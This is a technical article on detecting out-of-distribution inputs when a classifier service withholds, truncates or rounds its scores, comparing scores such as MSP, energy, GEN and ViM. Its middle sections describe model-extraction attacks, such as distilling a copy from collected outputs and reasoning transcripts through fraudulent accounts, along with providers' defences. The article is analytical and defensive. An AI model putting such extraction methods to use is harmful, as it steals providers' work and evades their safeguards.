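# Out-of-distribution detection, abstention and deferral when a model's full outputs are withheld

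## What the detectors read, and why outputs are restricted

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs unlike the data a machine-learning model was trained on. Most classifiers need it because they have no way to return "none of these". A network that sorts photographs into cats, dogs, foxes and rabbits will put a photograph of a lorry into one of those four classes, and may assign that class a high probability. Engineers therefore add a check that scores how familiar the input looks. When the score is too low, the system declines to answer (abstention) or passes the input to a person or another model (deferral).

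Most of the common checks compute that score from the model's own numerical outputs. People who run a model on their own machines can read all of those outputs, but a provider's service often returns only a few of the numbers, rounded numbers, or just the answer. Providers restrict outputs mainly to protect the model from copying and its training data from exposure, but this can also remove the client's means of noticing a bad prediction.

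### From an input to a label

A neural-network classifier works in stages. Its layers turn the input, say the pixels of a photograph, into a list of numbers known as features, often several hundred or several thousand of them. The last layer combines the features into one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials:

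p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the logit of class k and p_k is its probability. The probabilities are positive and add to one, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. Suppose a photograph of a cat gets the logits 4 for cat, 2 for dog, 1 for fox and 0 for rabbit. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 65.7, so the probabilities are 0.831, 0.112, 0.041 and 0.015.

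A language model repeats this path for every token, which is a word or a piece of one. It computes features from the text so far, assigns a logit to each token in its vocabulary, turns the logits into probabilities and picks a token, often by a weighted random draw rather than by taking the most probable one. Then it adds the token to the text and starts again. Producing a 300-token answer therefore involves 300 probability vectors, each with thousands of entries, and a chat user sees none of them. Services that report token probabilities usually give them as logarithms, called logprobs.

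### Four scores and a threshold

Four scores recur in OOD detection. All logarithms here are natural ones, so entropy comes in nats.

| Score | Formula | Value for the cat photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | max_k p_k | 0.831 |
| MaxLogit | max_k z_k | 4 |
| Energy score | log Σ_j exp(z_j) | 4.19 |
| Entropy | −Σ_k p_k log p_k | 0.60 |

A higher MSP, MaxLogit or energy score indicates a more familiar input, though much of the literature puts a minus sign in front of the energy, which reverses its direction. Higher entropy indicates a less familiar input. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and log 4, about 1.39, when four classes share it equally.

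The identity log MSP = MaxLogit − energy connects three of the scores. In the example, 4 − 4.19 is −0.19, and exp(−0.19) is about 0.83. MSP therefore depends only on how far the top logit exceeds the others. MaxLogit and the energy score also depend on the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. When several separately trained models process the same input, a check can also use ensemble disagreement, which is how much their predictions differ, but it then needs some output from each model.

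In selective prediction, a system answers only when the score reaches a set threshold, and coverage is the share of inputs it answers. For example, a test of the animal classifier might use 25 photographs, 20 of the four animals and five of other things. Fifteen of the animal photographs get an MSP of 0.9, four get 0.7 and one gets 0.5. The five OOD photographs get 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. With the threshold at 0.7, the system answers 19 animal photographs and two OOD ones, so coverage is 21 out of 25, or 84%. If the system defers, the other four go to a person. Raising the threshold to 0.9 excludes every OOD photograph, but coverage drops to 60% and five animal photographs also go to a person.

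Researchers compare detectors with two further metrics. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of in-distribution inputs pass. In the example, 95% is 19 of the 20 animal photographs, which puts the threshold at 0.7. Two of the five OOD photographs also pass, so the FPR95 is 40%. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counted as half. Of the example's 20 × 5 = 100 pairs, the animal photograph scores higher in 89 and ties in four, so the AUROC is 0.91.

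An AUROC of 0.91 looks good and an FPR95 of 40% does not, though both describe the same 25 scores. The FPR95 should matter more to a service that can't turn away many legitimate inputs. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay at 0.91 if a provider published the MSP, its logarithm or any other strictly increasing function of it. Rounding can change the AUROC, however, because it creates many ties.

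Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested MSP, the simplest of these scores, on images, text and speech. MSP did badly as a literal measure of confidence, since a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute such results to the exponential in softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. MSP was much better at ranking inputs. The AUROC for digits against the noise was 90%, because real digits usually scored even higher than the noise did. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the AUROC was 95% against pictures of scenes.

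MSP also separated right answers from wrong ones on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 93%, even though the model gave its wrong answers an average probability of 80%. A threshold on MSP can therefore flag both unfamiliar inputs and errors on familiar ones, provided that someone sets it from test data rather than treating an MSP of 80% as an 80% chance of being right.

MSP works less well when unfamiliar data are similar to familiar data. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a part-of-speech tagger on newswire and used MSP to detect words from weblogs. The AUROC was 61%, where guessing gives 50%. They also tried scoring inputs by how far the whole probability vector diverges from a uniform distribution, which equals log K minus the entropy for K classes. The results correlated closely with those of MSP. The smaller probabilities therefore seem to have added little on their tasks, which is mildly encouraging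 for a client who receives only the top one.

### Levels of access

A provider can cut the path from input to label at any stage, or blur what comes out. From most to least detailed, the usual levels look like this for the cat photograph:

| Level of access | What the client receives |
|---|---|
| Features | Several hundred numbers or more from the layer before the logits |
| Logits | 4, 2, 1, 0 |
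| All probabilities | 0.831, 0.112, 0.041, 0.015 |
| Top-k probabilities, with k = 2 | Cat 0.831, dog 0.112 |
| Rounded probabilities, to one decimal | 0.8, 0.1, 0.0, 0.0 |
| Label only | Cat |
| Accept-or-decline only | Accept |

The upper part of this order is strict. The logits can be computed from the features and the last layer's weights, and the probabilities can be computed from the logits. Features also support checks that class scores can't. Hendrycks and Gimpel built one such detector with an extra component trained to reconstruct the input, and it beat MSP on some tasks by measuring the quality of the reconstruction.

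Further down, the order is only a convenience, because neither the top-2 output nor the rounded output contains all the information in the other. The top-2 output gives the largest probability exactly but does not show how fox and rabbit split the remaining 0.057. The rounded output has an entry for every class, but fox and rabbit both round to zero and the four entries no longer add to one. A provider can apply both restrictions at once.

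In the bottom two rows, the client receives only a label or an accept-or-decline verdict. A bare label has no confidence attached, so the client cannot tell a photograph that scored 0.83 from one that scored 0.30. An accept-or-decline verdict is a single bit, but the provider may have computed it from the logits or the features, so it could be more useful than the label to a client concerned only with unfamiliar inputs. However, the client cannot move the verdict's threshold, so it can measure only one trade-off between accepted and rejected inputs. A full set of scores would give the whole curve and therefore the AUROC.

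### Why providers hold outputs back

The most discussed reason for restricting outputs is to prevent copying. In model extraction, someone sends a model many queries, collects the answers and trains a copy on them. A label from the four-class example carries at most two bits of information. The probability vector also shows that this particular cat looks much more like a dog than like a rabbit, and the copy can learn from that resemblance too.

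The standard technique for using such information is knowledge distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to match the outputs of another (the teacher). Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, a proposal for protecting services that return scores, describe an attacker who minimises this quantity over the collected queries:

L = Σ_i KL( softmax(z_i / T) ‖ softmax(ẑ_i / T) )

In this formula z_i is the teacher's whole vector of logits for query i, ẑ_i is the copy's, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they differ more. The temperature T, a number above 1, flattens both distributions so that the smaller entries count for more. At T = 2 the cat photograph's probabilities become roughly 0.58, 0.21, 0.13 and 0.08, which makes the ranking of the three wrong classes clear enough to train on. Citing earlier work, Wang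 and colleagues write that full score vectors make this training far more sample-efficient than labels alone. The copier therefore needs fewer queries, each of which costs money and risks detection.

Wang and colleagues point out that a heavy legitimate customer and an extraction campaign spread over many accounts can look much the same in query volume and inputs. Providers therefore set their extraction detectors cautiously, to avoid banning paying customers, and let some extraction through. Restricting outputs avoids the need to identify who is extracting the model, but it affects every customer. *Caliber* proposes giving noisy scores only to accounts that the provider has flagged, and clean scores to the rest. The noisy scores should still look plausible, so an honest customer flagged by mistake might keep using them in an OOD check without noticing.

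Privacy gives providers a separate reason to restrict outputs. Models tend to fit their training records more closely than new records of the same kind, and so tend to assign them higher probabilities. An outsider who holds a particular record, such as one patient's scan, can submit it and judge from the score whether the model was trained on it. If the training data came from a clinic for one disease, confidently inferring that the scan was included reveals something about the patient. OOD detection also relies on scores being higher for familiar data, so a provider that makes scores less precise to hide membership will tend to make OOD detection harder too. Withholding scores altogether can still leak membership information, because a model usually makes fewer mistakes on its training records, and the predicted label is enough to show a mistake.

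### The distillation campaigns reported in 2026

Copying is a current concern for the largest providers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying the capabilities of its Claude models without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Wang and colleagues cite the same totals as part of the case for their defence.

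Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes campaigns by seven laboratories based in China. It attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, roughly nine times the February total for all three companies.

These are one company's counts of activity against itself, and the attributions rest on evidence such as IP addresses and request metadata, which outsiders cannot inspect. But the US government has made a similar accusation. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, names six companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and dates the start of the activity to late 2024 or earlier. It lists variants of GPT, Gemini and Grok as targets alongside Claude.

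The campaigns collected text. Anthropic's February account describes finished responses, answers that Claude had graded against a rubric, and reasoning that Claude wrote step by step on request. It mentions no logits or token probabilities. In the Alibaba case, according to Anthropic, the operators saved reasoning transcripts and turned them into training examples for Alibaba's Qwen models.

A label from a four-way classifier carries very little information, so a model trained to copy the classifier learns much more if it also sees the scores. A language model's answer is hundreds of tokens long, and another model can train on it directly without any probabilities. Withholding token probabilities therefore removes one source of information but leaves a large one, because a provider selling answers has to give them to its customers.

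The providers' recent defences concentrate on accounts and on text, especially the model's intermediate reasoning. Anthropic reports that Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a study that measures how much more cyber capability a student model gains from the exact reasoning traces than from what users normally see (final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions). Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates, based on "early evidence", that the amount of harvested data fell by around 90 to 99%.

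Publishing token probabilities would still add to what a copier learns from each exchange, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier extraction from commercial language-model services. But hiding scores takes away most of what a copier wants from a classification service, and only a supplement to what the copier gets from a language-model service. It may also deprive the language model's honest clients of the most direct evidence of how sure the model was.

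Restricting a service's outputs makes some scores impossible to compute and others only coarser, depending as much on the score as on the restriction. It also matters whether the check can run before the restriction applies. In the setting Wang and colleagues describe, the provider has full access to its own confidence scores when the model makes a prediction, whatever it later sends to the client. An internal detector could compute the energy score at that point, compare it with a threshold and release only a flag or a refusal. The client would then benefit from the logits without seeing them, but would have to trust the provider's threshold.

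## Image classifiers that return fewer class scores

Much of the research on OOD detection uses classifiers trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and it gives a fairly detailed picture of what a client loses when it receives fewer outputs. The usual test uses ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs as in-distribution inputs and photographs of other things as OOD inputs. ResNet-50-D, a typical network in these tests, turns each photograph into 2,048 features, then 1,000 logits, then 1,000 probabilities, but a service built on it might return only the five largest probabilities.

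### The constant that softmax removes

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, which amounts to one number per photograph. Add a constant c to every logit, and the factor exp(c) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, where it cancels:

exp(z_k + c) / Σ_j exp(z_j + c) = exp(c) exp(z_k) / (exp(c) Σ_j exp(z_j)) = p_k

Adding a constant c to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but raises MaxLogit by c. It also raises the energy score by c, because log Σ_j exp(z_j + c) = c + log Σ_j exp(z_j). A client who has only the probabilities therefore cannot recover either score.

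A three-class classifier might give one photograph the logits (10, 5, 1) and another the logits (4, −1, −5). Each logit of the second photograph is 6 lower, so both photographs get the same probabilities, 0.9932, 0.0067 and 0.0001, and no formula that uses the probabilities alone can separate them. Their energy scores are about 10.007 and 4.007, so an energy-score threshold of 7 would accept the first photograph and decline the second.

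The client can still work out the difference between any two logits, because log p_i − log p_j = z_i − z_j. It is missing only a constant added to every logit, which a copier hardly needs. The distillation loss described earlier compares softmax(z / T) for the two models, where this constant cancels, so exact probabilities are enough to compute the loss at any temperature. Withholding the logits but returning every probability at full precision therefore prevents honest clients from computing MaxLogit and the energy score, but does not hinder a copier that uses this loss. Publishing the energy score alongside the probabilities would reveal every logit, since z_k = log p_k + energy.

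### How much the level is worth

The value of the missing number varies a great deal between models. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, compared scores on six ImageNet classifiers and averaged the results over six sets of OOD photographs. These are the FPR95 values, in per cent:

| Classifier | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy |
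|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | 74.95 | 66.39 | 64.33 |
| Swin | 54.19 | 47.94 | 48.67 |
| ViT | 45.21 | 39.92 | 40.86 |
| Eva | 40.88 | 36.63 | 34.78 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 56.76 | 55.93 | 63.70 |
| ResNet-50d | 77.82 | 80.26 | 86.06 |
| Average | 58.30 | 54.51 | 56.40 |

On MobileNetV3, a small network with 5.5 million parameters, a client who has to use MSP instead of the energy score accepts over ten percentage points more of the OOD photographs. But on ResNet-50d, the same change lowers the FPR95 by eight percentage points.

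This happens because the other 999 logits push the two scores in opposite directions. When some of them are large, they increase the sum of exponentials, which raises the energy score but lowers MSP, since MSP divides by that sum. Whether this helps depends on which photographs have large runner-up logits. Shijo and colleagues tried both adding the other logits to MaxLogit and subtracting them, and found that adding worked better on MobileNetV3 and subtracting worked better on ResNet-50d.

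MSP has a slightly higher average AUROC (82.12%) than MaxLogit (81.89%) or energy (80.66%). On average, losing the logits worsens detection at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar photographs but makes little difference to AUROC. MobileNetV3 is an exception, with an AUROC six points higher for energy than for MSP.

A smaller experiment suggests that MaxLogit may not be the best use of logits. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, argue that softmax can destroy informative structure in the logits. They trained an ordinary network on 5,000 handwritten digits and tested it on four sets of other images. MaxLogit had a higher AUROC than the entropy of the probabilities on only one set. The distance from an image's logit vector to the logit vectors of nearby training images beat entropy on all four,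 but a client would need the logits of many in-distribution images to compute it.

### GEN, a score for probabilities alone

Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, took up the problem from the position of a client. Commercial classifiers are often black boxes with confidential training data, so they asked how well a detector could do with nothing except the softmax probabilities. Their answer is a generalised entropy. Sort the probabilities from largest to smallest, write p_(m) for the m-th, and compute

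G(p) = Σ_{m=1}^{M} p_(m)^γ (1 − p_(m))^γ

The score is −G, so a higher score means a more familiar input. The exponent γ lies between 0 and 1, and M is the number of classes included. The paper uses γ = 0.1 and M = 100 for ImageNet.

Training pushes a classifier towards giving all the probability to one class, so its output for a familiar photograph should be close to that ideal, where G is zero. A small exponent γ magnifies slight departures from the ideal. At γ = 0.1, a class with probability 0.5 adds 0.87 to the sum, the most any class can add, and a class with probability one in a million still adds 0.25. In ordinary entropy, they would add 0.35 and 0.00001.

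This sensitivity is also why GEN leaves out the least likely classes. If the 900 least likely classes had a probability of one in a million each, they would hold less than 0.1% of the total probability but add 226 to the sum. At one in ten million each, they would add 180. The difference of 46 is more than fifty times the most that a single class can add, and it may be only noise. Liu and colleagues warn that such random variation can change the order in which the score ranks photographs.

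GEN was tested on six ImageNet classifiers against four OOD sets: OpenImage-O (a broad mix of objects), Textures, iNaturalist (plants) and ImageNet-O (photographs selected because they fool ImageNet classifiers). The table gives average percentages over the four sets for Swin, a transformer, and BiT, a large convolutional network. ViM is a 2022 method that also uses features.

| Score | Outputs needed | Swin AUROC | Swin FPR95 | BiT AUROC | BiT FPR95 |
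|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Top probability | 87.58 | 43.36 | 76.97 | 78.69 |
| Energy | All logits | 87.81 | 34.96 | 77.44 | 81.80 |
| GEN | Top 100 probabilities | 91.46 | 32.28 | 80.00 | 81.00 |
| ViM | Features and logits | 94.09 | 31.01 | 90.53 | 42.50 |

GEN beats the energy score on both models, although the energy score uses outputs that GEN does not. On BiT, however, GEN's FPR95 is no better than MSP's, and a service running at that threshold would accept about four in five OOD photographs with either score. ViT, another transformer, is the only one of the six models on which the energy score has a higher AUROC than GEN, at 94.89% to 94.31%. MSP's AUROC on ViT is 89.33%, so GEN still closes most of the gap between MSP and the energy score.

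The independent rerun by Shijo and colleagues supports this result. GEN's average FPR95 was 50.45%, lower than that of MSP, MaxLogit or energy. On MobileNetV3, where losing the logits worsened detection most, GEN scored 69.86%, closing about half of the gap between MSP and energy. On average, a client who applies a good formula to all the probabilities seems to detect out-of-distribution inputs better than one who computes the energy score from the logits.

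GEN's advantage over MSP may be smaller than the main results suggest. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the usual protocol, which evaluates methods directly on the test sets, isn't suitable for real applications, so they also tested GEN on SUN and Places, two sets of scene photographs they had not used before. GEN's average AUROC across the six classifiers was 4.2 points higher than MSP's on the original sets, but only 0.8 points higher on these two.

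Full probability vectors also allow an older method, KL matching, which compares a photograph's vector with a typical vector for each class. On BiT, KL matching had an FPR95 of 56.45%, far better than GEN, but the two performed about equally over all six classifiers. KL matching requires labelled examples to build the typical vectors. A client with its own photographs of all 1,000 classes could perhaps build them by sending the photographs to the service and averaging the replies, but this would take a great many queries.

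### Access to features

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, starts from the features of the training photographs and finds the directions in which they vary most. A new photograph's features then split into a part along those directions and a residual outside them. A long residual means that the features occur in a combination the training data rarely produced. ViM multiplies its length by a constant α, which brings it to the scale of the largest logits, and subtracts it from the energy score:

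ViM = energy − α × (length of the residual)

The last layer can discard much of this residual, which then can't be recovered from the logits. BiT has 2,048 features and 1,000 logits, so at least 1,048 independent directions in its feature space have no effect on the logits. Swin has 1,024 features, so it has at least 24 such directions, while ViT has 768 and need not have any. Consistent with this, ViM's AUROC exceeds GEN's by 6 to 11 points on the three classifiers with more than 2,000 features, and by less than 3 points on the three with 1,024 or fewer. But the first three are convolutional networks and the others are transformers, so the number of features may not be the cause.

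Liu and colleagues partly justify working without features by citing the neural collapse hypothesis, under which the features of a well-trained classifier contain very little information beyond what is in the logits. ViM's results on BiT are hard to reconcile with that hypothesis. Its AUROC on Textures is 98.92%, compared with 81.48% for GEN, but on iNaturalist the two are less than a point apart. For SUN and Places, the supplement to *GEN* gives a six-model average of 83.50% for ViM and 83.89% for GEN, so ViM gained no advantage from its access to features on photographs of scenes. That may be why Shijo and colleagues, whose OOD sets include both SUN and Places, found ViM slightly ahead of GEN on AUROC and behind it on FPR95.

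Full access also has limits. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, collected 655 photographs from ImageNet's validation set that belong to none of its classes, such as a small fish called a Denison barb that ImageNet labels as an electric ray. They ran 21 detectors on eight ImageNet classifiers. For every classifier, the detector with the lowest FPR95 used features. But the best combination had an FPR95 of 64.4%, so a provider with access to everything would accept nearly two thirds of these photographs. In the same tests, one of the eight classifiers, EVA02-L, had an FPR95 of 16.9% on NINCO, an earlier and easier set.

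### Keeping only the top k

GEN uses only the 100 largest of the 1,000 class probabilities, which suggests that a provider could withhold the other 900. Liu and colleagues varied the number of probabilities used on Swin and BiT and found that the 100 largest were enough. In the supplement, they extended the test to the other four classifiers and reported that adding more classes made detection worse on all of them except ViT.

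A service is more likely to return five or ten classes than 100, but there is little evidence on how well GEN works with so few. The supplement plots results at M = 2, 10, 50, 100 and upwards but gives no numerical values for them, and it doesn't test M = 5. The accompanying text recommends M = 100 as a generally good choice. The trend at the upper end is not enough to conclude that ten classes work as well as 100.

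Very small values of M are risky because each class contributes to GEN according to p(1 − p), which is the same for 0.9 as for 0.1. If one photograph's top two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.09 and another's are 0.1 and 0.09, GEN gives them identical scores at M = 2, even though the model is confident about the first and very uncertain about the second. Including more classes separates them. If the second photograph's next probabilities are about 0.08 each, its G is about 3.9 at M = 5, while the first photograph's can't exceed 3.3. At M = 10 the figures are 7.7 and at most 5.7. A client who receives two or three probabilities should probably use MSP, which distinguishes these photographs by their top probability alone, and one who receives ten could reasonably try GEN on its own data first.

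The energy score is easier to assess under truncation because with a single logit it is MaxLogit. The supplement to *GEN* includes tests with 1, 2, 5, 10 and more of the largest logits, and detection again got worse on most classifiers as the number grew. In the printed results for one logit and all 1,000, average AUROC on ResNet-50-D falls from 75.47% to 71.25%, and only ViT gains from the full set, by a third of a point. Clients of a service that returned the five largest logits could therefore still compute a useful energy score. They could not compute one from five probabilities, which lack the constant needed to recover the logits.

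A client that receives only the top k class scores can still use the maximum softmax probability (MSP) unchanged, provided the service doesn't also round it. The same is true of the difference between the two largest logits when k is at least 2. KL matching in its usual form no longer works, and ordinary entropy becomes uncertain because the client can't see how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. Clients of language-model services have the same problem.

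### Useful logits far down the ranking

The advice to drop the tail seems to conflict with a finding by Shijo and colleagues. They ranked each photograph's logits from largest to smallest and tested how well the logit at each rank separated ImageNet from iNaturalist. In Eva, a large transformer, the 190th and 900th largest logits did about as well as the largest, while the 2nd and 350th hardly separated the datasets. In ResNet-50d, the 190th, 350th and 900th all separated them, but the 2nd did not.

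They turned this into a detector called ATLI (adaptive top-k logits integration), which needs some preparation for each model:

1. Run training photographs through the model and record the mean and standard deviation of the logit at each position.
2. Make artificial OOD examples, half by blending pairs of training photographs equally and half by sampling improbable feature vectors.
3. Keep the 100 positions that best separate the training data from the artificial examples.
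4. Give each position a plus sign if its logit is higher on average for the training data, and a minus sign otherwise.

ATLI scores a new photograph by adding its largest logit to the average of the 100 signed logits, all standardised with the figures from the first step. Its average FPR95 was 47.78%, against 50.45% for GEN and 54.51% for MaxLogit. Preparing it with only 1,000 training photographs gave almost the same result.

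Both findings can hold because the two methods use the tail differently. GEN always counts probability in the tail as a sign of an unfamiliar photograph. In a model where familiar photographs have the higher values at some position, that position moves GEN's score in the wrong direction, whereas ATLI gives it the opposite sign. GEN also adds the contributions without standardising them or selecting the useful ones, so several hundred noisy classes can outweigh a few useful ones. ATLI itself got worse on almost every model when it included more positions.

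The probabilities may also lack part of the signal. The logarithm of the 900th probability is the 900th logit minus the energy score. If the 900th logit is informative because all the logits are higher or lower for familiar photographs, softmax removes that difference. None of these studies tested ATLI on log-probabilities, which would show how much of the signal remains.

A client that receives only the top-k outputs can't see most of the useful logits. Shijo and colleagues also tried a version that uses the 10th to 80th logits for every model, and its average FPR95 was 50.20%, close to GEN's. They chose that range after looking at results on the OOD test sets, which biases the result in its favour. TRIM, a 2024 method by Kim, Kim and Hyun, needs outputs closer to what a service might return. It uses about ten probabilities, which Shijo and colleagues describe in one place as the 7th to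 16th largest and in another as the 6th to 15th. In their tests, TRIM had an average FPR95 of 63.46% and an AUROC of 77.21%, both worse than MSP. Shijo and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, but on this evidence a client that receives 16 probabilities would do better to use MSP, which needs only the largest, than TRIM.

### Rankings that change with the model

Results from one classifier don't reliably predict results from another, even when the two share an architecture. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 models that differed only in how they were trained on ImageNet. The kind of OOD image explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The interaction between detector and model explained another 21%, far more than the choice of either alone. Training methods that raise accuracy by blending images tend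 to narrow the range of the largest logits, so these logits overlap more between in-distribution and OOD images. As a result, many detectors did worse on the more accurate models, though GEN's decline was negligible.

MSP ranked low in that study partly because it also gives low scores to images the model misclassifies. This may not matter for a system that abstains, since a client would usually want to decline those images anyway. MSP's AUROC was 90.72% when Krumpl and colleagues compared OOD images with photographs the model had classified correctly, and 67.70% when they used photographs the model had misclassified. MSP separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 84.75%. GRAM, a detector that uses the network's intermediate layers and was one of the best at OOD detection, scored 50.03% on that task, which is no better than chance.

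Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, also varied the architecture. They compared 22 scores, half computed from logits or probabilities and half from features, on classifiers for four sets of small images. Scores based on probabilities were the best at catching misclassified images on every architecture, but the best scores for detecting OOD images depended on the architecture. On VGG-13, a convolutional network, MaxLogit and energy did best when the OOD images were similar to the training data, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the images became less similar. On ViT, the best scores were mostly those that measure how poorly a few main directions reconstruct the features.

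They also tried to predict which scores would suit a new model from measurements of how tightly its features cluster by class. A predictor fitted on VGG-13 worked well on ResNet-18, another convolutional network. Compared with always using the strongest single score, it cut the average shortfall from the best available score by 55 to 80%. On 47 ImageNet models, however, a random shortlist did about as well as a predicted one of the same length. The measurements also require features from the training data and the weights of the last layer, so only the provider could make them. A client has to use its own familiar and unfamiliar photographs to test the few scores its access allows.

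### A second model on the client's side

A client still has the photograph, so it can run another model on it instead of using the provider's scores. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight vision-language models, which measure how well an image matches a piece of text. They gave each model the 1,000 ImageNet class names and the names of about 20 closely related classes for each one, listed by a GPT model. The score is the share of the image's total similarity that falls on the ImageNet names. On their 655 difficult photographs, the models' FPR95 averaged 58.6% and the best model's was 51.3%, compared with 64.4% for the best ordinary classifier with full access to its features.

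The comparison somewhat favours this method, because the GPT model was asked to name close relatives of ImageNet classes, such as different breeds, and over half of the photographs show such relatives. The remaining errors seem to come mainly from missing names. When the researchers supplied the correct names for the OOD photographs, which no client could know in advance, the average FPR95 fell to 13.8%.

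Such a check needs only the provider's list of classes, so it works even with a service that returns labels without scores. But it tests whether the photograph belongs to one of those classes without using the provider's prediction. A photograph of a fox that the service labels as a dog would therefore pass if "fox" is on the list.

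## Classification services that round or perturb their scores

A service that returns a score for every class can still weaken a client's checks by rounding the scores or adding noise to them. Rounding weakens the checks most at the top of the scale, where confident classifiers score most inputs. Noise affects the whole scale, and the client may not notice it.

### Ties near 1

A service that rounds to two decimals returns 1.00 for every top probability of 0.995 or more. How soon a classifier reaches that point depends on the top logit's lead over all the others combined:

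lead = z_top − log Σ_{j≠top} exp(z_j)

MSP = 1 / (1 + exp(−lead))

A lead of 5.3 gives an MSP of 0.995, so at two decimals every larger lead also rounds to 1.00. At one decimal, the limit is a lead of 2.9, and each extra decimal raises it by about 2.3. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (2018) states a general lemma that once limited precision has turned the top output into 1, raising the top logit further does not change that output.

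Suppose a client sends three familiar photographs and three OOD ones, and the service rounds halves up.

| Photograph | Exact MSP | Three decimals | Two decimals | One decimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar 1 | 0.9997 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Familiar 2 | 0.9990 | 0.999 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Familiar 3 | 0.9960 | 0.996 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| OOD 1 | 0.9955 | 0.996 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| OOD 2 | 0.9800 | 0.980 | 0.98 | 1.0 |
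| OOD 3 | 0.7000 | 0.700 | 0.70 | 0.7 |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

The exact scores rank the familiar photograph above the OOD one in all nine pairs. When the scores are rounded to two decimals, three pairs tie, and each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (6 + 1.5) / 9, or 0.83. At one decimal, six pairs tie and the AUROC is (3 + 3) / 9, or 0.67.

Ties also limit where the client can put its threshold. With exact scores and a threshold of 0.9960, the client answers the three familiar photographs and declines the rest, for a coverage of 50%. With two decimals, the strictest threshold that lets it answer anything is 1.00, which admits four photographs, including one OOD, so it can only choose a coverage of 67%, 83% or 100%. It could get back to 50% by declining one of the four tied photographs at random, but three times out of four it would decline a familiar one. With one decimal,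 it can only choose 83% or 100%.

Real classifiers also give the maximum score to some inputs they misclassify. *Leveraging Semantic Embeddings for Safety-Critical Applications* (2019) compared confidence scores for selective prediction and found a range of such inputs, so no useful threshold on the softmax score could catch every error.

Rounding MaxLogit or the energy score to one or two decimals should barely affect detection, because neither score is capped at 1. Rounding causes problems after softmax, which turns all large leads of the top logit over the others into probabilities just below 1.

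### Measurements of rounded scores

Nobody seems to have published a test of OOD detection or selective prediction with scores rounded to a given number of decimals, as a service might return them. The closest evidence concerns the number of bits used in the softmax calculation.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) found the effect by accident while comparing confidence scores on image classifiers for *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. To save disk space, they stored logits as 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. MSP became much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, because softmax was rounding large probabilities to exactly 1. Going back to 32 bits only partly solved the problem. The table gives some of their results on familiar test images, for ViT and a smaller convolutional network (CNN). BREEDS is a set of ImageNet photographs grouped into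 broader classes, and AUROC here measures how well a score separates correctly classified images from misclassified ones.

| Classifier and data | Precision | Images with rounding errors | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 16-bit | 92.16% | 69.30% |
| | 32-bit | 81.79% | 85.85% |
| | 64-bit | 1.88% | 94.90% |
| ViT, BREEDS | 16-bit | 80.19% | 72.65% |
| | 32-bit | 52.59% | 88.88% |
| | 64-bit | 0.42% | 94.35% |
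| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 16-bit | 41.54% | 91.98% |
| | 32-bit | 1.47% | 93.73% |
| | 64-bit | 0.00% | 93.73% |

Rounding does more harm with the more accurate classifier, since it is also more confident. ViT classifies 98.76% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, so a client that declined images at random would have an error rate of about 1.24% at any coverage. Averaged over all coverage levels, 64-bit MSP lowers the error rate to 0.10%, but 16-bit MSP lowers it only to 0.76%.

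Just below 1, 16-bit numbers are about 0.0005 apart, so the 16-bit rows should roughly resemble a service that rounds to three decimals. At 32 bits, a top probability has to be within about a ten-millionth of 1 to become exactly 1, and ViT's was that close for four in five CIFAR-10 images. A service that rounded this model's scores to six decimals would return 1.000000 for all of those images. Rounding to two decimals would presumably be much worse, but how much worse for unfamiliar images is unknown, because Jaeger and colleagues tested rounding only on familiar ones.

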